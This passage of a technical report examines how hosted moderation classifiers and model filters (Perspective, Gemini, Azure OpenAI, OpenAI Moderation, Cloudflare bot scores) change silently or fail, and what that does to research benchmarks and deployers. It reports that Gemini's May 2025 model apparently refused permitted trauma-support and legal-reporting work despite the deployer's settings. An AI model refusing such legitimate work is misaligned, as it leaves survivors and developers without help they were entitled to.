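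For toxicity, *W* was 0.097, so the blocked share of prompts changed by about ten percentage points on average across thresholds. *W* was 0.189 for threats and 0.153 for severe toxicity, but only 0.046 for flirtation, an experimental score. A forum that had rechecked its toxicity threshold and assumed a similar change for threats would have underestimated the change for threats by about half.

### How far the figures apply to an ordinary forum

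The dataset probably exaggerates the change a typical forum saw. Its creators chose the sentences by their old scores, and toxic sentences are rare on ordinary web pages, so a band of 25,000 high-scoring sentences will include many that the old model scored too high by mistake. A different model makes different mistakes, so it will tend to score those sentences lower even if it is no more lenient overall, an effect called regression to the mean.

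Scores also fell on texts that nobody had chosen for their scores, so selection does not explain everything. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic that other researchers had published only a few months earlier. Its expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts, dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. They looked for an announcement that would explain the drop and found none.

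The UDDIA result also shows that at least part of the change came late in the more than two years between the two scorings of RealToxicityPrompts, because UDDIA's published scores were recent. The two scorings alone can't distinguish one big update from many small ones.

### Fewer flags do not mean a better or a worse classifier

Neither the fall in the number of prompts scored as toxic nor the size of the shift shows whether Perspective became more accurate. For example, 11,000 of the 21,744 prompts that scored above 0.5 in 2020 might really have been toxic. About 10,300 of the 21,744 later scored below 0.5. If those 10,300 were all harmless, the newer model still flags all 11,000 toxic prompts, but if they were all toxic, it flags only about 700. Measuring the change in accuracy requires human labels, and Pozzobon and colleagues compared only scores.

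They listed the prompts whose scores changed most, and many of the drops are obvious corrections to the scores of harmless text. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01, "Are you developing an IoT product" went from 0.78 to 0.02, and a sentence introducing arthropods went from 0.84 to 0.11.

The largest rises are less clear. Most of those prompts contain swear words inside compounds or odd spellings, such as "They have made assloads of animated shorts", whose score rose from 0.14 to 0.60. A model that looks up whole words may have no useful entry for "assloads", while one that processes text letter by letter can find the swear word inside it. If the version described in 2022 was in service by February 2023, that would explain these rises rather well. But the sentence about animated shorts probably wouldn't make anyone leave a discussion, so the old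 score may have been better by Jigsaw's definition.

These lists show extremes and give little information about the thousands of other prompts. Among the prompts that stopped counting as toxic, Pozzobon and colleagues found many with the words "black", "white" and "sex". The newer model probably stopped treating some harmless mentions of race as attacks and also started to miss some racist ones, but the proportions are unknown.

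### Rankings that mixed several versions

Researchers used Perspective to measure toxicity, and the silent updates changed their results. HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, compares language models on many tests, one of which uses 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. HELM's software collects five continuations of each prompt from every model and sends them to Perspective. The main result is the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that count as toxic.

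HELM's maintainers scored each model's output with Perspective once and did not update the result. In April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 models on the leaderboard. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which changed 24 ranks. For expected maximum toxicity, 18 values and 21 ranks changed. Models added recently kept their values, as expected if Perspective had changed before they were added. The leaderboard therefore ranked models using scores from different versions of Perspective.

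OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved most. Its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090, which lifted it from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 0.101 but slipped from 31st to 34th as others passed it. A developer choosing between the two in early 2023 would have seen text-davinci-002 wrongly listed as less toxic.

Models changed places easily partly because their scores were so close. After the rescoring, the fifteen models from 20th to 34th place all had toxic fractions between 0.086 and 0.101. Gaps that small may be partly noise even when the classifier does not change. The models with the lowest toxicity, most of them Cohere's own, barely changed rank, so the update preserved the broad division between the least toxic models and the rest.

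Two habits of researchers made the problem worse. The first was copying older results. The UDDIA paper compared its method with others whose scores came from a 2021 paper, when Perspective tended to give higher toxicity scores. This gives a newer method an unearned advantage, because a more lenient version of Perspective scored it. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything on the same version, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had in print, and an older method called DAPT looked less toxic.

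The other habit was to score new continuations but keep the old labels on the prompts. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and thousands of the "toxic" ones no longer counted as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues also updated the prompt labels, the models' measured toxicity rose again, especially after toxic prompts, probably because the milder prompts had left the toxic group. Keeping the old labels made language models look safer than they would have if a single version of the classifier had scored both prompts and continuations.

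Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date they were scored, and rescore older outputs before using them in comparisons. They also propose that leaderboard maintainers keep a control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores have changed, every earlier model needs rescoring too.

### The case for retraining and the case for versions

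Jigsaw had good reason to retrain, because the first version of TOXICITY often gave high scores to harmless comments containing words such as "gay". These words appeared disproportionately in abusive comments in the training data, so the model had learned to treat them as signs of abuse. Jigsaw added Wikipedia articles that used the same words, labelled as non-toxic, until the balance of toxic and non-toxic examples for each word matched the rest of the data. It then tested the models on template sentences, swapping in different identity terms. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) finds that version 1 performed poorly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and that version 5 treated the terms more equally.

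If a forum had been able to pin version 1, it might have gone on flagging its gay members for years. People also invent slurs and coded terms, often to get past filters, and Conversation AI acknowledged that its models could not detect kinds of toxicity that were not in their training data. A frozen classifier therefore misses more toxic text over time, although its scores for any given text stay the same.

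Pozzobon and colleagues don't object to any of this, but they ask the maintainers of such services to version their models and notify users consistently. The two sides disagree mainly about what a vendor owes its users when it retrains. Returning a version number with each score would have taken Jigsaw almost no work, since it already numbered releases, and a dated list of changes would have taken a little staff time. Keeping old models running is more expensive, and it would have kept models with known biases in use. A few months of overlap would have let deployers compare two versions on their own comments without requiring Jigsaw to keep the old one indefinitely.

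Jigsaw did none of the three consistently. Including a version number in each response would have been the easiest, and its absence did much of the damage. With one, HELM's maintainers could have seen at once that their results came from different classifiers.

### How much research depended on one service

At least 241 research papers use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 use it as a baseline for judging other classifiers, 61 use it to evaluate language models, and 50 use it to measure how people talk online. Another 29 concern filtering training data, and 18 examine Perspective itself. The real total is certainly higher, because the search covered only three databases and some of the papers found could not be retrieved.

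Some researchers have used Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to grade the finished model. If the classifier wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, the filter removes the dialect from the training data, and the model gets a better grade for never using it. Because Perspective is retrained, two teams that filter the same web pages at a threshold of 0.5, one in 2020 and the other in 2023, end up with different training data and may not know it.

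Anyone who wants to study the service after it closes can use a public archive of Perspective scores for about 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Its creators collected six scores for each text between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They recorded the time of every request because Perspective offered no version number. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to fetch from the original datasets.

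RealToxicityPrompts is among the 77, so researchers can now add a third set of scores to those from 2020 and 2023. They can't use the archive to recover the scores that earlier models would have given to texts nobody scored at the time. If Jigsaw updated a model during those three months, the archive also mixes scores from two versions, although the timestamps might help someone find when the change happened.

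### The closure

In 2021 Rieder and Skop asked what would happen if Google decided to stop the project. Jigsaw has since announced, in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, that the service will stay active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026. It offers no direct help with migration, though it mentions that Perspective has inspired other tools.

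Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has become more capable and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. A general language model can judge a comment by whatever rules a forum writes for it. But Perspective has handled almost two billion requests a day, so its closure leaves many deployers with work to do, and the small ones are the least likely to have anyone to do it.

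A deployer who wants to compare a replacement with Perspective has to collect Perspective's scores for its own comments before the service stops. At one request a second, scoring a million stored comments takes nearly twelve days. Because quota requests closed early, a deployer who thought of this in autumn could no longer ask for a faster rate.

### What forums do next

Discourse, a company that makes forum software, has an official Perspective plugin that can warn people before they post something that looks toxic and flag posts for moderators after they appear. In the documentation, Discourse suggests a threshold of about 0.85 for the warning and 0.9 for the flag. A forum can also switch from the standard toxicity model to the severe toxicity model, for which Discourse considers a threshold as low as 0.7 reasonable. The standard model flags an affectionate message with a swear word in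 it at the default settings, but the severe model doesn't.

Discourse's staff now direct forums to the company's AI plugin, which uses a general language model to review posts according to instructions that each forum can adapt. Discourse also recommends newer "Decision models" in its workflow feature. The change gives moderators more control, since they can explain in plain words that swearing between their members is friendly, but it also moves them from one hosted model to another. In January 2026, eisammy (2026) complained in *Discourse Google Perspective API* that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their community and that Perspective was their only other toxicity tool. Another participant replied that Gemini Flash 2.0 was several versions old and suggested the current one.

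A language model given an instruction may answer only yes or no, so the old threshold can't be applied. Even if the replacement returns a score, the old threshold can't be carried over. Discourse recommends thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7 for two models from the same vendor, which the same raters helped to train. Perspective's own scores also shifted between 2020 and 2023 under the same name and definition of toxicity. Another company's classifier will have its own definition and raters, so there is no reason to expect its 0.9 to match Perspective's.

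Some replacements make this easy to overlook. Sieve's *Migrate from Google Perspective API* advertises an endpoint that accepts requests in Perspective's format, so that many applications need to change only one web address. The old code then keeps requesting TOXICITY scores and compares the new scores with the old τ, so the deployer has in effect carried out a silent update on its own users.

To avoid this, a deployer has to choose the threshold again using labelled comments, as with the move to omni-moderation. A forum can keep Perspective's scores for comparison by using a mode in Discourse's plugin that scores existing posts and saves the results. The plugin stops checking new posts while this mode is on.

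Forums that do nothing may not notice the closure right away. The plugin flags posts after publication, so from January 2027 posts will presumably appear as usual but moderators will stop receiving flags, which they could easily mistake for a lack of toxic posts.

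## Filter changes in Gemini and Azure OpenAI that customers noticed first

Google's Gemini models and Azure OpenAI both have a safety filter built into the platform, so a deployer sends one request and gets back either a reply or a block. This saves work but makes changes harder to trace. When an application starts refusing requests it used to answer, the vendor may have retrained the filter, replaced the language model or changed how the platform applies the deployer's settings. In the two cases below, from May 2025 and January 2026, customers noticed a change and asked the vendor about it, but its public replies did not explain the cause.

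### A dated name that changed models

Google released a paid preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4 April 2025 under the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. On 6 May it released a successor, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, and redirected the old name to it. Kilpatrick (2025) announced both changes on Google's developer blog in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a post mostly about the new model's coding ability. Near the end, Kilpatrick tells existing users that "no action is required" because of the redirect. Kilpatrick does not mention which requests the new model would refuse.

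The redirect from the old Gemini model name was public but easy to miss. Willison (2025), who maintains software for calling Gemini, rushed out a release supporting the new name before reading far enough to learn that the old name already led to the same model.

Developers normally read a dated model name as a snapshot, because a date identifies one release and Google has separate "-latest" aliases for customers who want each new one. But Google's documentation was ambiguous about previews. In September 2025, Google's *Gemini models* listed preview names as ending in a version, like stable names, but warned that previews were "not stable" and that the availability of their endpoints could change. A customer could reasonably take this to mean that a preview name might stop working, not that Google might serve a different model under it. The page warned about swaps without notice only for experimental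 models.

The free experimental version kept the March model longer than the paid preview did. On 7 May, the day after the redirect, a user reported in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) that responses from gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 still carried that name.

Gemini's responses include a "modelVersion" field, which Perspective's users did not have, so customers of the paid preview could see the switch from 03-25 to 05-06 if they looked. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one customer who had requested 03-25 found 05-06 in that field after spending hours looking for a fault in their own code. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025), another customer asked why Google's email about discontinuing 05-06 did not mention 03-25, and wrote, "We're using it," although requests for 03-25 had been going to 05-06 for weeks.

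Google also runs Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. The redirect apparently did not apply there, so for a time the same name led to different models on two Google services. Developers in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* tested this by using a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed to minimize randomness, then comparing the text, length and word probabilities of the replies. On Vertex AI, the two dated names gave completely different results, and the 03-25 preview matched the experimental March version.

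On 26 June, Google redirected both previews to the stable gemini-2.5-pro, and in November it set their shutdown for 2 December, according to its changelog (Google, 2026). Over the 242 days from its release to the planned shutdown, the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 pointed to the March model for 32 days, to the 05-06 preview for 51 and to gemini-2.5-pro for 159.

### The trauma-support apps

Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, was building a platform that turns survivors' accounts of sexual violence into structured reports for legal use. Darcy told The Register, a technology news site, that after the May release Gemini refused this material even though the app's safety settings allowed it, according to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*. He said it also refused to provide general mental-health support that it had previously given. He described the same problem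 in InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse.

A post on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, appears to come from the same project. The app had its own safety filter, which users could switch off. The developer wrote that the model now refused to engage "even with every filter disabled", answering with "I can't help with that" or empty boilerplate. The post names 05-06 as the model, so it is unclear whether the app had moved to it deliberately or was still requesting 03-25. One participant blamed the redirect, while another replied that the preview was meant for testing, not production.

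Nearly all of this comes from one developer. The forum post offers examples on request but includes none, so readers can't judge how often the model refused or how its replies to the same prompt had changed.

Google confirmed that it knew of the report but did not explain the change, according to Techzine. It responded to the separate complaints about the redirect eight days after they began and promised to take the feedback on dated names into account, but it did not address refusals in that response.

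### A filter block or a refusal by the model

An application built on Gemini can refuse a request at three points. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes two of them. Built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, are always on. Separate filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content follow the deployer's settings. The third is the language model itself, which is trained to decline some requests regardless of the filter settings.

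The adjustable filters rate the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. The deployer chooses the level at which blocking starts, or turns the filter off. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the filters rate probability, not severity, so "The robot punched me" might rate higher than "The robot slashed me up". A survivor's account of a rape could easily rate high for sexually explicit content, so an app like Darcy's needs that filter off.

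Filter blocks and model refusals appear differently in API responses. According to Google's documentation, in 2025 a "blockReason" in the response meant that the filter had blocked the prompt, and a separate field gave the reason if it had blocked the reply. On Google's newer interface, a block returns status 400 with a code such as "safety" or "prohibited_content". When the model itself refuses, the request succeeds and the reply is ordinary text, so software that counts blocks will not count the refusal.

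The developer's post describes written refusals, which a filter does not produce. Google had also just released a new language model, and there is no direct evidence that it changed the filter. It is therefore more likely that the new model declined requests the March model had accepted than that Google changed the filter. Techzine reported that the update had apparently made the filter settings unusable, but they may have worked as before, since they never controlled the model's own refusals.

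A raw response with a "blockReason" would overturn this explanation, but the public accounts don't contain one. Deployers who turn the filters off may also have less to inspect afterwards. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the OFF setting on Vertex AI stops the blocking and removes the safety metadata from the response.

While Vertex AI still served both models, a deployer could have tested the explanation by sending the refused prompts to both there with identical settings. If only 05-06 refused, and did so in ordinary text, the model caused the refusals. Comparing 03-25 on Vertex AI with 05-06 on the other service would have given weaker evidence, because the two platforms might filter differently.

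### Redirects of stable names in 2026

Google continued to redirect model names after the complaints. On 26 February 2026 it announced the shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and eleven days later it pointed that name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By July, Google was promising at least two weeks' notice before deprecating a preview model. It recommended stable models for most production applications because they "usually don't change", and gave gemini-3.5-flash as an example.

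On 8 October Google deprecated gemini-3.5-flash and routed requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. It also deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, which was eight weeks old, and routed requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. Google's changelog has no earlier notice of either change.

Unlike shutting a model down, redirecting keeps applications working even if nobody updates them. That is probably better for the garden shop's chat assistant. It's worse for applications that depend on what the model will and won't discuss, and for forums that review posts with a Gemini Flash model, because an error on the first day is easier to notice than a gradual rise in refusals.

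### Two Korean requests for news

Azure OpenAI's filter returns a severity level for each category of harm, so customers can see more directly when its judgements change. Lee (2026) reported such a change in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 28 January 2026. Lee, a developer at the electronics company LG, gave two example requests in Korean. One asked whether there was any recent IT news, and the other asked the assistant to check the internet for news about the situation in Yemen. Lee wrote that Azure had previously blocked both as high-severity violence but now rated them low and let them through. LG had not changed its filter configuration.

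By default, Azure blocks content rated medium or high severity and allows content rated low, so the new rating is enough to explain why the requests now passed. Microsoft reserves a high violence rating for content such as terrorist propaganda, recruitment and the planning of attacks. A request for IT news contains none of this and should probably be rated safe. A request for news about Yemen is less clear-cut, because Microsoft's definition of medium includes references to terrorist groups, but it is still far from the definition of high.

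Language may have contributed to the original mistake. Microsoft specifically trained and tested these classifiers on eight languages, including Japanese and Chinese but not Korean, and warns that quality may vary in others.

Lee asked Microsoft whether it had changed the classifier, whether the change was intentional and whether customers could see a history of changes. A week later, Manas Mohanty, a Microsoft support moderator, posted the accepted answer. Mohanty summarised the problem as sensitive prompts getting through, and reported that support staff had supplied filter settings that blocked them. Lee had confirmed that these settings resolved the case. Mohanty didn't say in the answer whether the classifier had changed. If the sensitive prompts were the two requests for news, the new settings also brought back the mistaken blocks.

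### Improvement, regression or configuration

Lee had asked whether the new ratings were an improvement, a loss of sensitivity or a temporary fault. The two requests cannot settle this, any more than Perspective's lower scores could show whether it had become more accurate. Suppose LG had kept 100 harmless and 100 harmful Korean texts, with the old filter's decision on each. These invented figures show how different two filters can be while treating the news requests identically:

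| Filter | Harmless texts blocked | Harmful texts blocked | The two news requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 12 | 90 | Blocked |
| New, if improved | 2 | 90 | Allowed |
| New, if more lenient | 2 | 60 | Allowed |

The last two rows differ only on the harmful texts. Customers rarely complain when a harmful text gets through, so a filter that has become too lenient can look like an improvement for quite a while.

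The remaining possibility is a change in settings. A different threshold would not change a text's rating from high to low, so a settings change would have had to act less directly. For instance, the platform might have applied a different version of the filter to LG's deployment, or LG's application might have begun sending different text along with the user's question. Microsoft could also have moved the boundaries between severity levels without retraining anything, and a customer who sees only the four levels could not tell this from a new model.

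Pinning an Azure API version does not rule out a filter change. LG's application requested version 2024-05-01-preview throughout, but according to an answer in another forum thread, *updates to content filtering*, Microsoft can tune the classifiers without changing the API version and publishes no changelog for them. The answer also mentions a feature from February 2025 that lets a deployer choose a filter configuration for each request. A deployer can use it to compare how two configurations currently treat the same text, but not to find out how the classifier behaved a month earlier.

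On 31 March 2026, another Azure customer reported in *Your request contains invalid content filter policy* (Khazraie Zamanpour, 2026) that calls to every model had begun to fail with an error about an invalid filter policy. The accepted workaround was to create new content filters. The report doesn't establish the cause, but a filter configuration that had worked that morning was apparently invalid by the afternoon.

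In *Azure OpenAI Model Upgrades*, a developer switched an application from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini and found that Azure's filter now rejected old prompts. The filter returned status 400, so this was a block rather than a refusal by the new model. But the developer had moved to a different Azure address at the same time, and the filter settings there may have been different, so the blocks can't be attributed to the model switch alone.

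Microsoft did acknowledge a change in one case. In *openai access blocked*, posted in September, Nell (2025) asked why Azure had suspended access after some test prompts. Mohanty replied that the product group had unblocked the account and "improved content filter", and that the rejected prompts now worked. Mohanty didn't specify whether the improvement applied only to Nell's account or also to all other customers, who would then have received a silent update because of one complaint.

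### What a stored response can settle

Some deployers reach a model through another company's service, which can prevent them from seeing why a reply ended. In 2026 a developer using the name CX_PROGRAMMER_AND_DESIGNER reported in *All Livekit Inference Gemini LLMs return "Completion_tokens=0" and stop responding* that a voice application had gone silent after one or two turns. The same code had worked the day before, and models from other companies still worked. LiveKit, the voice platform between the application and Gemini, showed that the model had generated zero tokens (word fragments) but did not pass on Google's reason for ending the reply.

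Another participant thought this looked like a safety block and suggested replaying a failed conversation directly through Google to see the reason. The developer suspected a moderation update on 21 May, but Google's changelog has no entry for that date, and a LiveKit team member could not reproduce exactly the same behaviour. The cause could have been a filter change, a fault at either company or something in the conversation.

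Users' memories of how a filter used to behave are also weak evidence that it changed. Users of AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, complained that finished replies had begun to vanish and asked *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* Someone who was apparently a Google employee replied that they had not seen the change and asked for a screen recording, but by then users could record only the new behaviour.

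On 12 February 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed that it had become slower and felt different. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the user posted a log entry that listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. The log didn't show why, but the likely reason was a cybersecurity check. In a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it was rerouting some users because of such checks and still planned to add notifications to tell them.

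## Outages: OpenAI's Moderation API and Cloudflare's bot classifier

When a hosted classifier stops responding, the deployer usually gets an error, and the vendor usually posts a notice with times on its status page. Outages are therefore much easier to date than the filter changes at Google and Microsoft. The number of requests that went unchecked is harder to determine, because the notices rarely give an error rate and some faults produce a score instead of an error.

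### OpenAI's incident record

OpenAI has reported at least seven incidents affecting its moderation endpoint, which its status page calls the Moderation API. Times in the table are in UTC.

| Date | Times | Length | Other services OpenAI named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2022 | 21:22 to 22:11 | 49 minutes | Image generation |
| 2 December 2022 | 17:47 to 21:34 | 3 hours 47 minutes | Image generation |
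| 20 December 2024 | 19:06 to 19:26 | 20 minutes | Image generation |
| 9 April 2025 | 18:45 to 19:34 | 49 minutes | Image generation |
| 1 to 2 November 2025 | 09:00 to 21:20 the next day | 36 hours 20 minutes | None |
| 5 March 2026 | 00:47 to 01:12 | 25 minutes | Language models, images, audio and others |
| 23 April 2026 | 16:44 to 17:57 | 1 hour 13 minutes | None |

OpenAI's *Elevated errors on Image and Moderation APIs* (2022) covers the first incident, and OpenAI reused the title for the second nine days later. OpenAI's *High error rate for Dall-e & Moderation API* (2024) and *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025) cover later incidents in which image generation and moderation again failed together. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two failed together. The image service may call the same classifier as the Moderation API, or the two may share servers.

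The outage lengths are approximate. Most start times are when OpenAI first posted about the problem, which may have begun a little earlier. The December 2024 incident began seven minutes before the first post. An incident can also stay open after the repair. On 2 December 2022, OpenAI had a fix in place after 27 minutes, then monitored it for another three hours and 20 minutes before closing the incident.

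None of these notices reports that every call failed. OpenAI's usual phrase is "elevated errors", with no percentage, so readers can't tell whether 2% or 90% of calls failed. In April 2026, OpenAI fixed the problem by adding capacity and warned during the recovery that some requests might still fail or time out.

An average can also hide large differences between customers. When OpenAI launched omni-moderation, a participant in the forum thread *Content Moderation API throwing Internal Server Errors* got status 500 from every example request made with one project's key, while the same requests worked with a key from the default project. Others in the thread got status 429, the code for too many requests. According to one participant, all but the highest-spending customers could send the new model at most 500 requests a minute. An application that sent 1,000 a minute would have had about half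 of them rejected even when the service was working normally.

The November 2025 incident lasted nearly five times as long as the other six combined. According to OpenAI, it ran from 2 a.m. on 1 November to 1:20 p.m. on 2 November, Pacific time, which is 36 hours and 20 minutes because the clocks went back an hour that night. OpenAI classed it as a "partial outage" and most of the shorter incidents as "degraded performance". It gave no cause for the November incident.

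The omni-moderation outage began five days after the old text-moderation models shut down. A deployer who saw errors that weekend could tell whether the outage or the shutdown was the cause by repeating a request. Calls to a withdrawn model fail every time, while some calls to omni-moderation should succeed during a partial outage.

### A guardrail step that never recovered

Retrying doesn't help if the fault is permanent, and the error code doesn't always show whether it is. Agent Builder was OpenAI's tool for building AI workflows by connecting steps on a screen, including guardrails. On 8 June 2026, a developer reported in *Guardrails Error omni-mod-internal-t returns 503 Service Unavailable* (2026) that a workflow ran normally until the guardrail step, which returned status 503. The error message included the model name omni-mod-internal-t.

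A second developer had the same problem, so they deleted the guardrail step and added it again. The new step had no "Error" output, the connector that presumably let a workflow take a different path when the check failed. The developer therefore couldn't choose whether to fail open or closed, and the whole workflow stopped with a general error message.

According to this developer, OpenAI's support chatbot asked for a dozen session and request identifiers, then suggested turning the guardrail off. The developer wanted to keep the guardrail's protection against self-harm content. The chatbot then suggested retrying the step in a loop until it worked, but the step kept failing and the loop never ended.

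OpenAI had deprecated Agent Builder five days before the first report, with shutdown set for 30 November. The second developer suspected instead that OpenAI had recently changed its moderation interface without updating the guardrail step to match. OpenAI has confirmed neither explanation, and an ordinary outage is also possible. Two users' reports are too few to show how many workflows failed, but they do show why a retry loop needs a limit and why the developer has to decide in advance what happens when the loop reaches it.

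### When only the classifier fails

For a chat application that fails open, an outage of the classifier alone is more dangerous than a larger one that also stops the language model. When only the classifier is down, the model keeps answering and nothing checks its answers, whereas an outage of both prevents the application from giving any reply, harmful or not.

Suppose a share *c* of classifier calls fails, and *d* is the share of model calls that fail among the requests whose check has failed. The share of requests that get an unchecked reply is

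*c*(1 − *d*).

If the model is unaffected, *d* is 0 and the share is *c*. If the model fails whenever the classifier does, *d* is 1 and no unchecked replies get through. If 30% of calls to each service fail independently, the share is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%.

The March 2026 incident was the only one of the seven in which OpenAI also listed its language models as affected. Pingoru, a site that collects vendors' status reports, has a copy of OpenAI's notice, *API Error Rates* (2026), which lists the text-generation endpoints as degraded alongside moderation. In the other six incidents, a chat application could probably still have received replies from the models. Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026) lists moderation as the only component affected in April.

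Some deployers had less protection than others in March. For a deployer that used OpenAI's classifier to check replies from another company's model, only the classifier would have been down. The same would have been true for a forum that uses the endpoint to check its members' posts, because people keep posting whether or not a language model is available.

### How many more harmful requests get through

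The damage over a month depends on how long the application runs unchecked and on how good the classifier is when it works. Let *m* be the working classifier's miss rate, and let *u* be the share of harmful requests that arrive while nothing screens them. If the application fails open, the share of harmful requests let through is

*L* = (1 − *u*)*m* + *u*.

The first term counts the harmful requests that the classifier checks but misses. The second counts those it never checks, all of which get through.

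November has 720 hours, and the 2025 incident lasted 36.33 of them, so *u* is 36.33 ÷ 720, or about 0.05. With a miss rate of 10%,

*L* = 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.145.

The share of harmful requests that reach the language model that month rises from 10% to about 14.5%. The model may still refuse some of them, so the share that get harmful replies is probably lower.

This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that every call failed for the whole 36 hours. It also assumes that the application failed open throughout and that harmful requests arrived evenly over the month. If only some calls failed, *u* shrinks in proportion:

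| Calls that failed during the incident | *u* | Harmful requests let through that month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |

Retries reduce *u* further. If half of all calls fail and failures are independent, a request with one attempt and three retries goes unchecked one time in sixteen. Failures tend to cluster during a real outage, so the benefit is smaller.

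The figure could be higher or lower depending on traffic. The incident fell on a weekend, when an office assistant gets few requests and a gaming chat gets many. If 10% of a month's harmful messages arrived during those hours and every check failed, *L* would be 19%. Someone who noticed the filter was down could also send harmful requests on purpose, which would raise *u* even if ordinary traffic didn't change.

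An outage raises the share let through by more when the classifier is better. With a miss rate of 2%, the same outage raises that share to about 7%, three and a half times the usual figure, whereas with a miss rate of 30% the share rises only to about 34%.

### The cost of failing closed

An application that fails closed lets no harmful requests through during the outage, so over the month its share falls slightly, to (1 − *u*)*m*, or 9.5%. In exchange, it refuses every legitimate request that arrives in those hours. If the working classifier's false-positive rate is *p*, the share of legitimate requests refused over the month is

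(1 − *u*)*p* + *u*.

With *p* at 1%, this comes to about 6%. A deployer with 100,000 legitimate requests a month would refuse about 6,000 of them instead of the usual 1,000. Only some of those customers will try again on Monday.

If the same deployer also receives 500 harmful requests a month, and about 5% of each kind arrives during the outage, it receives roughly 5,000 legitimate requests and 25 harmful ones in that time. Failing closed turns away 200 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops, which is worthwhile if one harmful request does more damage than 200 refusals.

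That ratio depends on the mix of traffic. At a service where one request in ten is harmful, failing closed blocks only nine legitimate requests for each harmful one. A longer outage raises both numbers in proportion, so a deployer can choose whether to fail open or closed before knowing whether the next outage will last twenty minutes or a day and a half.

All of this applies only if the application detects that the check has failed. Sixteen days after OpenAI's long outage ended, Cloudflare's bot classifier failed in two ways at once, only one of which produced errors.

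### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a classifier to score each request to a site on whether it comes from a person or a program, and the site's owner writes rules that block or allow requests based on that score. The classifier judges web traffic instead of text, but site owners depend on Cloudflare's model in the same way that deployers of a hosted guardrail service depend on its vendor's model.

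Cloudflare updates the classifier every few minutes by sending a new file to every machine on its network. The file lists the traits of a request, called features, that the classifier uses. In an account published on the day of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to the database query that assembles this list. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the database permissions so that users could see an additional set of tables. The query did not specify which set to read, so it began to return duplicate rows.

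The classifier used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for at most 200. The duplicates took the list past that limit. What happened next depended on which of two versions of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, was serving a customer:

- The newer version had no code to handle an oversized file, so it crashed. Visitors to sites that used it got an error page with a status code in the 500s.
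- The older version kept running without an error, but it gave every request a bot score of 0.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers' visitors. Engineers needed about two hours to identify the file as the trigger. Cloudflare was updating its database machine by machine, so for a while each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down as well. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, had most traffic flowing by 14:30 and restored everything by 17:06.

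As part of the repairs, engineers made two of Cloudflare's own services bypass the newer proxy at 13:05 and fall back to an older one. The older proxy had the fault too, but it failed in a different way that did less damage to those services.

Most customers who were not already logged in could not reach Cloudflare's control panel to change their rules, because the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for checking that a visitor is human, and Turnstile had stopped loading. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the panel again for almost an hour. A deployer who wants to switch off a failing guardrail, or switch to a second one, needs a way to do it that doesn't depend on the failed vendor.

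ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, saw the newer proxy's failure as a surge of status 500 responses. A count of server errors would not have included the requests that the older proxy scored wrongly.

### A score that escapes error handling

Cloudflare's *Bot scores* defines the valid range as 1 to 99. A low score means the request probably came from a program, and a high score means it probably came from a person. A score of 0 means the classifier did not evaluate the request, and the documentation warns that it does not mean the request is safe. However, a rule can still compare 0 with a threshold.

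One version of Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots*, a page of suggested rules, recommends blocking any request that scores below 30 unless it comes from a known good bot, such as a search engine's. During the outage, this rule would have blocked ordinary visitors because their requests scored zero. Cloudflare confirmed that customers with rules to block bots would have seen many false positives.

Another edition, which Cloudflare last updated in April 2026, includes that rule along with a pair of narrower ones. The first blocks requests that score exactly 1. The second gives those that score from 2 to 29 a challenge, a test to show that the visitor is human. Neither rule applies to a score of 0:

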